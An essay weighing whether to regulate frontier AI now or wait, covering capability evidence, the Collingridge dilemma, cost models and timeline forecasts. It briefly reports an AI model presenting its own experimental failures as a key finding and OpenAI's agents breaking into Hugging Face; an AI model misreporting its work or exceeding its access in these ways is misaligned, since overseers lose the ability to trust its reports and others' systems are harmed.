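*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the scores. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, its models' uncertainty about the next piece of text, measured as a number of equally likely options, now shrinks by about 14% a year instead of 2%. The ratio between the two rates depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

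The steep line may have a mundane explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that two years of ordinary research then reached its models all at once around March 2026. In that case the company was catching up, and the steep line will not last. The data fit this account fairly well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact, but doubts that he is right.

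Broader measures of ability do not show a similar break. According to Techkoll, METR researchers think one possible reason is that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and using them well can raise test scores without improving text prediction. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the text-prediction measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. He says large-scale reinforcement learning made models much more capable but hardly changed their scores on this measure.

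The steep part of the graph covers less than a year and may only show OpenAI catching up, so it is not a strong reason to move a forecast by decades. The flat part is more useful for judging skeptics' arguments. Someone who looked only at this measure would have thought OpenAI stood still from 2023 to late 2025, when its models learned to reason through difficult problems. A stall in one method of improving AI doesn't mean that AI has stalled. METR's separate tests of public models point to fast progress overall. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

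### Work that AI still does badly

The best evidence that powerful AI is still far away comes from ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October the two best models met 65% of those standards on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to replacing Epoch's staff. The models may have met the easier standards, and a manager would have rejected or sent back every task.

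Some of the mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A person who made this mistake and didn't notice would not be ready to run experiments alone, however good they were at mathematics. Claude Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow.

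*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none met its employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. That gap supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that benchmark scores reveal little about real work. But if the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it in one try.

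*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports an even lower score, 12% for the best model, on a new benchmark of specialist work in fields such as chip design, biology and law. The benchmark was designed to be hard for the leading models, so a low score at launch is not very informative. The speed at which the score rises will be more informative. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

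The job market is also consistent with powerful AI being far away. In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found no widespread displacement of workers, although employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Slow adoption would prevent widespread displacement however capable the models were. The threshold that Hong and colleagues describe would have the same effect, since a company that has to check and repair all of an AI's work saves little by using it. Under either explanation, employment could look normal until shortly before AI could do most jobs, so employment data are a poor way to tell whether that point is near.

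Robots are further behind. In November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid, and the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at simple tasks. This matters a lot for LeCun's comparison with a cat, but less for forecasts of powerful AI, because powerful AI only has to do mental work.

The evidence makes it equally hard to be confident that powerful AI is decades away or that it will arrive in two or three years. A date in the 2040s is still a reasonable guess, but anyone who holds that view now has to explain why the remaining weaknesses, which seem to be poor judgment and a failure to notice mistakes, will take twenty years to fix when many others took one or two.

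### Harms that do not need powerful AI

Criminals are already using AI models that cannot pass Epoch's tests. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to the news site CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The increase seems to be recent. On October 8, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, still linked to data showing that cyber incidents had been flat since the release of Claude Fable 5.

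The agency also said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. Opponents of frontier regulation can reasonably argue that if ordinary precautions stop the attacks, a government might do more good by helping hospitals install updates, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, than by demanding safety plans from AI companies. Rules for developers also can't recall an open model that criminals have already downloaded.

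It is much less helpful to someone who argues that the danger depends on powerful AI. The attackers needed only a model that made familiar attacks easy enough to repeat, not one that could invent a new kind of attack, let alone match skilled people at most mental work. The models available to them also keep improving. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open models score about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed ones did six or seven months earlier. When a leading model gains a new ability, defenders therefore have roughly half a year before anyone can download something similar, and they can use that time only if they know about the ability. A law that makes developers disclose what their models can do could help defenders find out, even if AGI is fifty years away.

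None of the attacks the agency described was a catastrophe. But an attack can do a billion dollars of damage, the financial threshold in California's law, without powerful AI or any AI at all. In 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine through the networks of shipping, drug and food companies, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. An AI agent that fails at most office work could still help a less skilled group do more than a billion dollars of damage in the same way. Mass casualties are a harder case, since current models can offer advice about biological weapons but can't do the laboratory work.

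## Whether to regulate early or wait for evidence

Nobody can say with confidence whether powerful AI is three years away or thirty, so legislators who write rules now may aim at the wrong danger. But if they wait until the danger is obvious, the rules may come too late to help. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and both sides of the AI debate still cite him.

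### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge argued that a society seldom knows what harm a technology will do while the technology is still easy to change, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, nobody knows enough about the harm to justify a change. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow", because companies, customers and other technologies have come to depend on what needs changing.

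Collingridge's main example was the car. As Croy (1996) recounts it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, a government in 1908 could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded gasoline. Today the problems are well known and very hard to fix. Officials who act early may also worry about the wrong thing. According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), when steam trains were new, the authorities mostly feared that passengers would die from lack of oxygen at speeds above 20 miles an hour.

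Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he looked for ways to make later correction easier. Many people who cite the dilemma leave this out, as if a government could only choose between acting blindly and acting too late. He thought a good decision was one whose mistakes could be found quickly and undone at little expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list some of the practical advice that follows from this, including keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few enormous ones, and choosing the option with low fixed costs when nobody knows what it would cost to correct a mistake. Collingridge distrusted projects with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialized infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle. Genus and Stirling find that scholars of responsible innovation cite the dilemma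 much more often than they engage with this part of his work.

Croy reasonably objects that flexibility costs money, so a developer deciding how much of it to buy needs some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge had ruled out such predictions. Croy answers that with most technologies, people are somewhere between total ignorance and learning too late, so they can make rough predictions and should use them.

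Collingridge was writing about choices between technologies, but his test also applies to laws, and it raises problems for both sides of the AI debate. He would probably have been wary of releasing an open model, because the developer can never recall it. He would have had similar doubts about a large licensing agency once an industry had organized itself around the agency's approvals.

### How each side uses him

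Adam Thierer quoted Collingridge's dilemma in a 2018 post for the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that campaigns against technology regulation. He thought its "implicit solution" was to control new technologies preemptively, while they are still young. He connected this with the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back an innovation until its developers prove it harmless. Some scholars have drawn that lesson from Collingridge, but Thierer did not mention Collingridge's own remedy. Thierer concluded that society would adapt and "muddle through", as it had before. This is closer to Collingridge's view than Thierer seems to have realized, since Collingridge took much of his thinking from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, whose most famous article is "The Science of 'Muddling Through'".

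Supporters of regulation tend to stress the other half of the dilemma, the danger of regulating too late. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, present the European Union's AI Act as a way out of it, because the Act regulates early but includes flexible arrangements like regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a system under official supervision before selling it. They acknowledge that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome.

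In most of their historical examples, however, the rules followed a disaster. The drug thalidomide caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies before Congress required rigorous clinical trials. In 1959, about one in 25,000 American and Canadian airline flights ended in a fatal crash. Regulators tightened the rules for decades, and the rate is now about one in 29 million. An opponent of early regulation could use the same numbers to argue that regulators do well when they learn from experience.

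The thalidomide case helps supporters of early regulation more if the story starts in 1938. A law passed that year required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug, and because of it the United States escaped most of the harm. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, used the law to hold up thalidomide's approval until reports of the birth defects arrived from Europe. Congress had passed the law in response to an earlier disaster, a poisonous medicine that killed about a hundred people. But the law gave officials a general power to ask for evidence, which they could use against a danger that nobody had in mind when Congress voted.

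### "We Must Act Now" and John Cochrane's reply

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and technology figures, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published "We Must Act Now", a short statement organized by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026) counted nearly two dozen Anthropic and OpenAI employees among the signatories. They warned that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They wanted economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start studying the economics of such AI at once and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it toward benefiting people. Korinek,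 quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune, said "We are driving in the fog" and attributed the urgency to how little economists know.

The economics writer Noah Smith declined to sign the statement because the organizers did not name any particular measure. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, Smith (2026) wanted to know exactly what the actions were, and warned of the politician's fallacy: we must do something, this is something, therefore we must do this.

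John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, rejected the whole approach. His first reaction, Axios reported, was "You must be kidding." He gave a fuller answer the next week on the podcast of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and it is the best current case for waiting.

Cochrane began by saying that economists usually presume markets work, so anyone who wants a regulation has to identify a market failure, show that the rule would fix it, and consider how the rule might go wrong. He thought the signatories had skipped all of this and was "a little embarrassed" for them.

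He then argued that people make technologies safe by using them. He gave the example of airplanes, which were dangerous at first. Nobody asked a regulator to tell Orville Wright where to put the flaps, and the industry dealt with safety problems as they came up. In an earlier essay, which the Hoover Institution summarizes, he asked when regulators or experts had ever correctly predicted the social effects of a new technology.

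Finally, he said that government can react "in real time" if harm appears. Unemployment was about 4.1%, so he saw no sign yet of the mass job losses the signatories feared. He argued that early rules could do damage, because vague fears had already deprived Europe of genetically modified food, and much of the world of nuclear power, for a generation. He also thought an agency that had to approve AI models before their release would be tempted to censor them, and he expected its first test question to be who really won the 2020 election.

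Cochrane believes, and hopes, that AI will be one of the defining technologies of the age, like the steam engine or the internet, and he does not think it is far away. He wants to wait before regulating because nobody knows what AI will do. That reason would be just as good if powerful AI arrived in 2028, so his argument does not depend on long timelines. Korinek also argues from uncertainty about what AI will do, but reaches the opposite conclusion.

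Cochrane's demand for a market failure is a good objection to the July statement, which was mainly about jobs. A company that replaces its staff with software may cause hardship, but economists do not usually count that as a market failure. A market failure is easy to name for catastrophic risk. If a model helps a stranger shut down a port, the developer bears little of the loss. If the loss is larger than everything the developer owns, even a successful lawsuit cannot make it pay in full. The developer therefore has too little reason to spend money on prevention. This meets only the first of Cochrane's tests, and someone still has to show that a given rule would help and would not be worse than the problem.

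The comparison with aircraft depends on how severe the first accident is. An early plane crash killed a few people, and others could learn from it. Learning from experience is much less attractive if the first bad AI failure could kill thousands.

Governments also find it hard to react quickly. Illinois enacted its frontier AI law in July 2026, but the audits it requires do not begin until January 2028. An administration can move faster by decree, but it may do so badly. The newsletter essay *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* notes that many people, including some who signed the July statement, criticized the Trump administration's export ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 as rash or arbitrary. The essay argues against urgency, and its main example is the General Data Protection Regulation, the European privacy law of 2016, which was supposed to protect consumers but increased market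 concentration. Yet the essay also says that the technologies covered by that law were already well understood at the time. If so, European legislators wrote a flawed rule even though they had waited until the technology was understood.

### The price of waiting

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, uses a concept from finance to argue for delay. A company that can postpone an investment holds what economists call a real option, which is valuable because the company can decide later, when it knows more. Rinehart argues that regulators hold the same kind of option and lose some of its value when they act early.

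A small model shows when the option is worth keeping. Suppose that a legislature can adopt a rule now or wait, and that waiting will reveal whether the danger is real. Five quantities matter:

- π is the chance that the danger is real.
- *H* is the loss that the rule would prevent if it is.
- *c* is the cost of the rule if the legislature adopts it now.
- *k* is the factor by which delay raises that cost.
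- *a* is the chance that, if the danger is real, the harm comes before the evidence does.

If the legislature acts now, it pays *c* whatever the truth turns out to be. If it waits, there are three possibilities. The danger may not be real, in which case waiting costs nothing. The danger may be real and strike first, which has probability π*a* and costs *H*. Or it may be real but the evidence comes in time, which has probability π(1−*a*), and then the legislature adopts the rule late at a cost of *kc*. Waiting is the cheaper choice when:

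*c* > π*aH* + π(1−*a*)*kc*

Take a 10% chance that the danger is real, a loss of 100, a rule that costs 3 now, and a delay that triples the cost. These numbers are only an illustration. Acting now costs 3, and the cost of waiting depends on *a*:

| Chance that harm comes before evidence (*a*) | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 1.81 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 2.72 | Wait, narrowly |
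| 0.3 | 3.63 | Act now |
| 0.5 | 5.45 | Act now |

Waiting is better than regulating early when *a* is below about 0.23, but this threshold depends heavily on the other inputs. It falls to about 0.07 if the danger is twice as likely to be real, or to about 0.02 if the loss is 1,000 instead of 100. It rises to 0.51 if a heavier rule costs 6 and prevents no more harm. This helps explain why people who would oppose a licensing system can accept a disclosure law.

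In the model, a long timeline lowers only *a*, because researchers have more years to find the evidence before anything goes wrong. It doesn't change the probability that the danger is real, the size of the loss, or the cost of the rule. But lowering *a* can be enough to justify waiting. If *a* is zero, the inequality reduces to *k* < 1/π, so with a 10% chance of danger, waiting is better unless delay makes the rule ten times as expensive. Someone who is confident that powerful AI is forty years away, and that only powerful AI is dangerous, has a good case for waiting.

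However, that confidence has to cover more than the date, because *a* concerns whether the evidence or the harm comes first. A disaster in 2060 could still come before the evidence if no earlier system could have shown what such systems do. A system that exists today could give years of warning if its early failures were small. Estimates of *a* differ widely, and they depend only partly on forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive.

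Supporters of early action often make claims about *k* and *H* instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after his 2024 veto, warns that early design choices persist as AI spreads into infrastructure, and that the opportunity to set up good governance may not last. Both are reasons to expect a high *k*. The report adds that inaction would be extremely harmful if the people who foresee the most extreme risks are right, which it treats as uncertain.

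### Rules that are hard to repeal and rules that produce evidence

The model leaves out two things that matter in practice, and they pull in different directions. It assumes that a mistaken rule costs *c* and then disappears. Real rules acquire defenders, such as the staff who enforce them, the consultants who help companies comply, and the large firms that have already paid to do so. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, mention the risk that prescriptive mandates will freeze early assumptions into law. Suppose that when the danger turns out not to be real, the unneeded rule lingers and costs 1 more. The cost of acting now rises to:

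3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9

Waiting then becomes the better choice at *a* = 0.3, where it had been the worse one. This is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma applied to law. By the time everyone can see that the rule is a mistake, it has become hard to change.

Cochrane's example of nuclear power shows how large this harm could be. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, compares Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, with ordinary coal plants. It gives a projection of about 4,000 early cancer deaths among people exposed to lower levels of radiation at Chernobyl, and an estimate of 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired electricity in 2010 alone. If excessive caution about nuclear power kept coal plants running, it caused deaths. But this is weak evidence against *early* rules, since the American industry's troubles grew after it had been operating for years.

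The model also assumes that evidence arrives by itself while the legislature waits. Much of the evidence about frontier AI is inside a few companies, and outsiders may see it only if somebody requires the companies to share it. Suppose that a reporting rule costs 0.5 and lowers *a* from 0.3 to 0.1, because officials learn about trouble sooner. If the legislature adopts that rule and postpones the heavier one, the expected cost is:

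0.5 + (0.1 × 0.1 × 100) + (0.1 × 0.9 × 9) = 2.31

Waiting with the reporting rule in place is better than acting now, which gives a loss of 3, or waiting with no rule, which gives a loss of 3.63. With these numbers, a person who values the option to wait should want the reporting rule. Rinehart nearly concedes this. He writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", although he thinks such risks are a matter for the federal government and that rushed state laws are a poor way to address them.

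Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend the time preparing to regulate well. Governments would introduce reporting duties, protect whistleblowers, build the capacity to test models before release, and adopt legal definitions that officials can update faster than a statute can be amended. Winter and Bullock also doubt that institutions will recognize the evidence in time when a trend is exponential. They cite the epidemiologists who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because it was less common than flu, and the International Energy Agency, which predicted for over a decade that the growth of solar power was about to level off.

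Winter and Bullock's proposal is the closest in the current debate to Collingridge's own remedy, but they probably understate the burden it would place on AI companies. They say their measures would impose only negligible burdens, but these include mandatory government testing before release. A company that had to delay a product while officials tested it would not consider that burden negligible.

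Reporting rules also produce evidence only if they cover the right events. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It finds that the European duty to report such incidents has important limitations and that state laws may be poorly suited to them. It recommends that regulators interpret the European law according to its purpose so that companies report these incidents. A legislature that waits for evidence gains less than it expects if its reporting rule misses the most informative accidents.

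### When the technology is hard to reverse

Rinehart treats regulation as the step that is hard to reverse. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to the technology itself. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how fast a society should adopt a new technology that speeds up economic growth but might turn out to be disastrous. In an essay excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, Cochrane uses Acemoglu's views as an example of the thinking he opposes.

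In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to the new one. There is some chance that a disaster is coming. If it comes, some of the sectors that switched will be unable to switch back, and they will go on suffering the damage. As quiet years pass, people gradually become more optimistic. If μ is the current belief that a disaster will come, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then:

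rate of change of μ = −λμ(1−μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman set μ, the initial probability of a disaster, at 20%. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts because they also include lesser disasters. They set λ, the yearly arrival rate, at 0.05, so a disaster would take twenty years on average to arrive if one were coming. With these values, twenty years without a disaster would lower the probability from 20% to about 8%. A sector should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which depends on μ, λ, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the size of the damage.

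The best path is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster later. If half of the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology and damage would be one to five times a sector's output, full adoption should take about forty years when the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost sixty years when it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay loses little of the total value when future gains are so large. This result holds only where damage would be severe. In sectors where the possible damage is small compared with output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

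In this model, private companies adopt the new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. This is the market failure that Cochrane asked for, although Acemoglu and Lensman assume it rather than measure it. They show that a government can improve on an unregulated market by temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors.

Both this model and Rinehart's argument account for the value of information, but they differ mainly on which mistake is harder to undo. The legislature should wait if a bad law would last for decades while companies could withdraw a bad AI product in a week. If the law is easy to amend but the technology is hard to withdraw, the legislature should regulate first and allow adoption as evidence comes in.

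Acemoglu and Lensman offer less support for frontier laws than they may seem to. Their policies restrict where people use a technology, which is close to what Andrew Ng recommends, and they compare their approach to the European rules for high-risk uses. Their model also counts damage only in sectors that have adopted the technology, so it leaves out attackers who, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, need not wait for adoption.

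Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. If Cochrane is right that people learn by using a technology, as they did with aircraft, slower adoption also slows learning, and some of the benefit of delay disappears. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and add that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else could prevent misuse.

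### Gene splicing and computer crime

Early rules have worked in some cases and done harm in others. They worked for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s some biologists feared that a modified organism might escape from a laboratory and spread catastrophically. Others thought this was far-fetched, and nobody had the experience to settle the question. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how researchers observed a moratorium while experts assessed the danger, then resumed work under tighter laboratory rules. No such catastrophe occurred, and the National Institutes of Health, which issued its guidelines in 1976, relaxed them over the following years as experience accumulated. American regulators approved human insulin made with the technique in 1982, so the early rules had not stifled the field.

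It is harder to show that the early rules prevented anything. The article classifies the case as a success but calls that classification contestable, since there would also have been no disaster if the danger was imaginary or everyone was lucky. The case is better evidence that early rules can be temporary and impose little burden, but even that may not carry over to AI. Public agencies paid for much of the biological research and could attach conditions to the money, and the researchers belonged to a small community where people knew one another. Frontier AI developers are private companies in fierce competition. The article also lists artificial intelligence among technologies so loosely defined that rules written for the named technology can easily miss the danger.

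The 1984 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act turned out worse. Congress passed the first version when few Americans had ever used a computer network, and the law depended heavily on whether a person had "authorization" to use a machine but did not define the word. On a literal reading, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), people could go to jail for sharing a password with a spouse or looking at non-work websites on an office computer. The law also discouraged some security researchers from probing systems for flaws, because they had reason to fear charges. The Supreme Court did not narrow the act substantially until 2021, and the Justice Department waited until 2022 to tell prosecutors not to charge researchers acting in good faith.

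Acting early on computer crime was only part of Congress's mistake. Computer break-ins were already happening in 1984, and waiting another decade would have left prosecutors with a patchwork of older laws. The lasting harm came from attaching criminal penalties to a vague term that took almost forty years to correct. The biologists' rules addressed an even less certain danger, but an agency could revise them as soon as it learned more.

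California's SB 53 is like the biologists' rules in that it directs a state agency to recommend updates every year, although the legislature still has to pass them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with its prison terms and open-ended "could lead to" test, is more like the computer crime law. If the test turned out to cover harmless work, researchers might have to wait for Congress or the courts to narrow it.

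## Whether a modest chance of early arrival justifies rules now

A legislator can believe that powerful AI is probably decades away and still want rules now, because the most likely arrival date matters less to her than the chance that powerful AI arrives before rules adopted later could take effect. Someone who expects powerful AI around 2050 may still see a 10% chance of it by 2031. If rules adopted later would not take effect until after 2031, anyone who tells a legislature to wait is asking it to accept a 10% risk that powerful AI arrives with no rules in place.

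The philosopher Toby Ord develops this reply in *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay from March 2026. He thinks it is a mistake to argue over whether timelines are short or long. Experts who know the same evidence still disagree by decades, so anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that many equally informed people are wrong. He recommends spreading probability across a broad range of years instead.

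### A spread of dates

Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, loosely defining it as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of possibilities, runs from three to 100 years from now. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five.

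Daniel Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but his forecast also covers a wide range of dates. He thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to become at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that this happens by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides the forecast by American presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. By this forecast, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

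Ord suspects that some disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. People who worry about catastrophe stress that the world could change within a few years, while more conservative people stress that 10 or 20 years is more likely. Both claims are consistent with Ord's own distribution.

He expects some ministers to take "nobody knows" as permission to believe whatever suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. Few people would defend the mayor, but the example doesn't settle how much the mayor should do. A 20% chance easily justifies an evacuation plan, but probably not moving the town. Volcanologists can also base their estimate on records of past eruptions,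 whereas there are no past cases of transformative AI to base a forecast on.

### How long a law takes

Ord thinks the arrival date will probably remain uncertain until it is very close, when governments will have time for only the crudest responses. How much time they need depends on a law's lead time, the years from when drafting starts to when the law first binds anyone.

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*, and most of its provisions took effect just under a year later, on January 1, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). But the legislature had already argued for months over SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024, as Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About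 SB53* recounts. Counted from that earlier bill's introduction, the process took nearly two years.

The European Union took much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and that enforcement began a year later. The postponed rules for high-risk uses will apply in two stages, the first more than six years after the proposal and the second more than seven. The general-purpose duties took less time than these dates suggest, because the 2021 proposal did not contain them. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, which can be faster than starting a new law.

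The probabilities Ord and Kokotajlo have published are enough for a rough estimate of the chance that AI arrives before the rule binds. Ord gives AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years, 20% within five, 50% within twelve and 90% within a hundred. Kokotajlo gives it 10% within one year and 28% by January 2029, reaches 50% in 2030, and gives 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037. The table shows the estimated chance if a legislature starts now and if it starts four years later, drawing straight lines between the published points and counting from March 2026.

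| What the lead time covers | Lead time | Ord, start now | Ord, start in four years | Kokotajlo, start now | Kokotajlo, start in four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, from introduction to first duties | 1 year | 3% | 20% | 10% | 55% |
| From SB 1047's introduction to SB 53's first duties | 2 years | 7% | 24% | 20% | 59% |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to general-purpose duties | 4.3 years | 16% | 34% | 51% | 68% |
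| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement of those duties | 5.3 years | 21% | 38% | 56% | 71% |

The two men are forecasting somewhat different things, so the columns are only loosely comparable. Kokotajlo's figures may also be too high as predictions. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that his group had been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, and that from now on the forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast that assumes no government action is a sensible baseline for a legislature deciding whether to step in, although this one also leaves out other non-technical delays.

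### Starting now or in four years

The added risk from waiting four years is the difference between the two columns. Supporters of early rules who quote only the "start in four years" figures would overstate their case, because a law begun today would also miss the earliest arrivals. On Ord's spread, the delay adds 17 or 18 percentage points to the chance that the law comes too late, whatever the lead time, because his probabilities rise at a fairly steady rate over the next decade.

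Under Kokotajlo's forecast, the effect of delay depends heavily on how long a law takes to come into force. Delay raises the chance that advanced AI arrives before the law takes effect by 45 percentage points for a law that takes one year, but by only 17 for one that takes as long as the EU's general-purpose AI duties. He gives a more than even chance that advanced AI arrives before such a slow law could take effect, even if work on it began today. Short timelines therefore support passing a quick law much more strongly than starting a slow one.

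In the model of Rinehart's argument for delay, waiting is the cheaper choice when:

*c* > π*aH* + π(1−*a*)*kc*

Here *c* is the cost of the rule now, π the chance that the danger is real, *H* the loss the rule would prevent, *k* the factor by which delay raises the cost, and *a* the chance that harm comes before evidence. Suppose that the legislature will know in four years whether the danger is real, and that harm follows at once when dangerous AI arrives. The points added by delay can then stand in for *a*. With the same illustrative numbers as before (π of 10%, *H* of 100 and *k* of 3), the results are:

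| Cost of the rule now | Cost of waiting if *a* is 17% | Cost of waiting if *a* is 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2, so act now | 4.8, so act now |
| 3 | 2.4, so wait | 5.0, so act now |
| 6 | 3.2, so wait | 5.5, so wait, narrowly |

The first column of results applies to Ord's forecast at all four lead times, and to Kokotajlo's forecast for a law as slow as the EU's general-purpose duties. The second column applies to Kokotajlo's forecast for a law as quick as SB 53. A modest change in the rule's cost or a switch of forecaster can reverse the conclusion about whether the rule is justified.

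The difficulty of repeal can also make waiting the better choice. If the rule costing 2 stayed in place after the danger turned out not to be real, and this cost 1 more, acting now would have an expected cost of 2.9 on Ord's spread, compared with 2.2 for waiting.

Assuming that harm follows arrival at once favors early rules. Ord is forecasting AI that *could* take over if its goals were wrong, so his date is a deadline for precautions. Developers might have solved the problem by then, or the system might spend years under close supervision before anything went wrong. If harm came before the later rule in only half the cases where AI did, *a* would fall to 8.5% and waiting would cost 1.4, so even the rule costing 2 could wait. On the other hand, people can do serious damage with AI that falls well short of Ord's definition, and his forecast leaves that damage out.

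The calculation also assumes that legislators will reconsider on a fixed date. If they wait for a warning instead, it must come at least one lead time before the harm. California would need a year or two of notice, and the European Union four or five years.

### Probabilities without a track record

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this whole way of deciding. Their fullest objection is in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter. If a forecaster announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, nobody would take the number seriously without asking where it came from. They see only three possible answers:

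- It may come from similar past events. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, but no past event is much like human extinction caused by AI.
- It may come from a reliable model. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of huge asteroid impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, because size and frequency are related in a way they understand. Nobody has such a model of AI and the people who govern it.
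- It may be a personal judgment. In that case, Narayanan and Kapoor think, it is a feeling "dressed up" as a number.

Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put it at 3% by 2100, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

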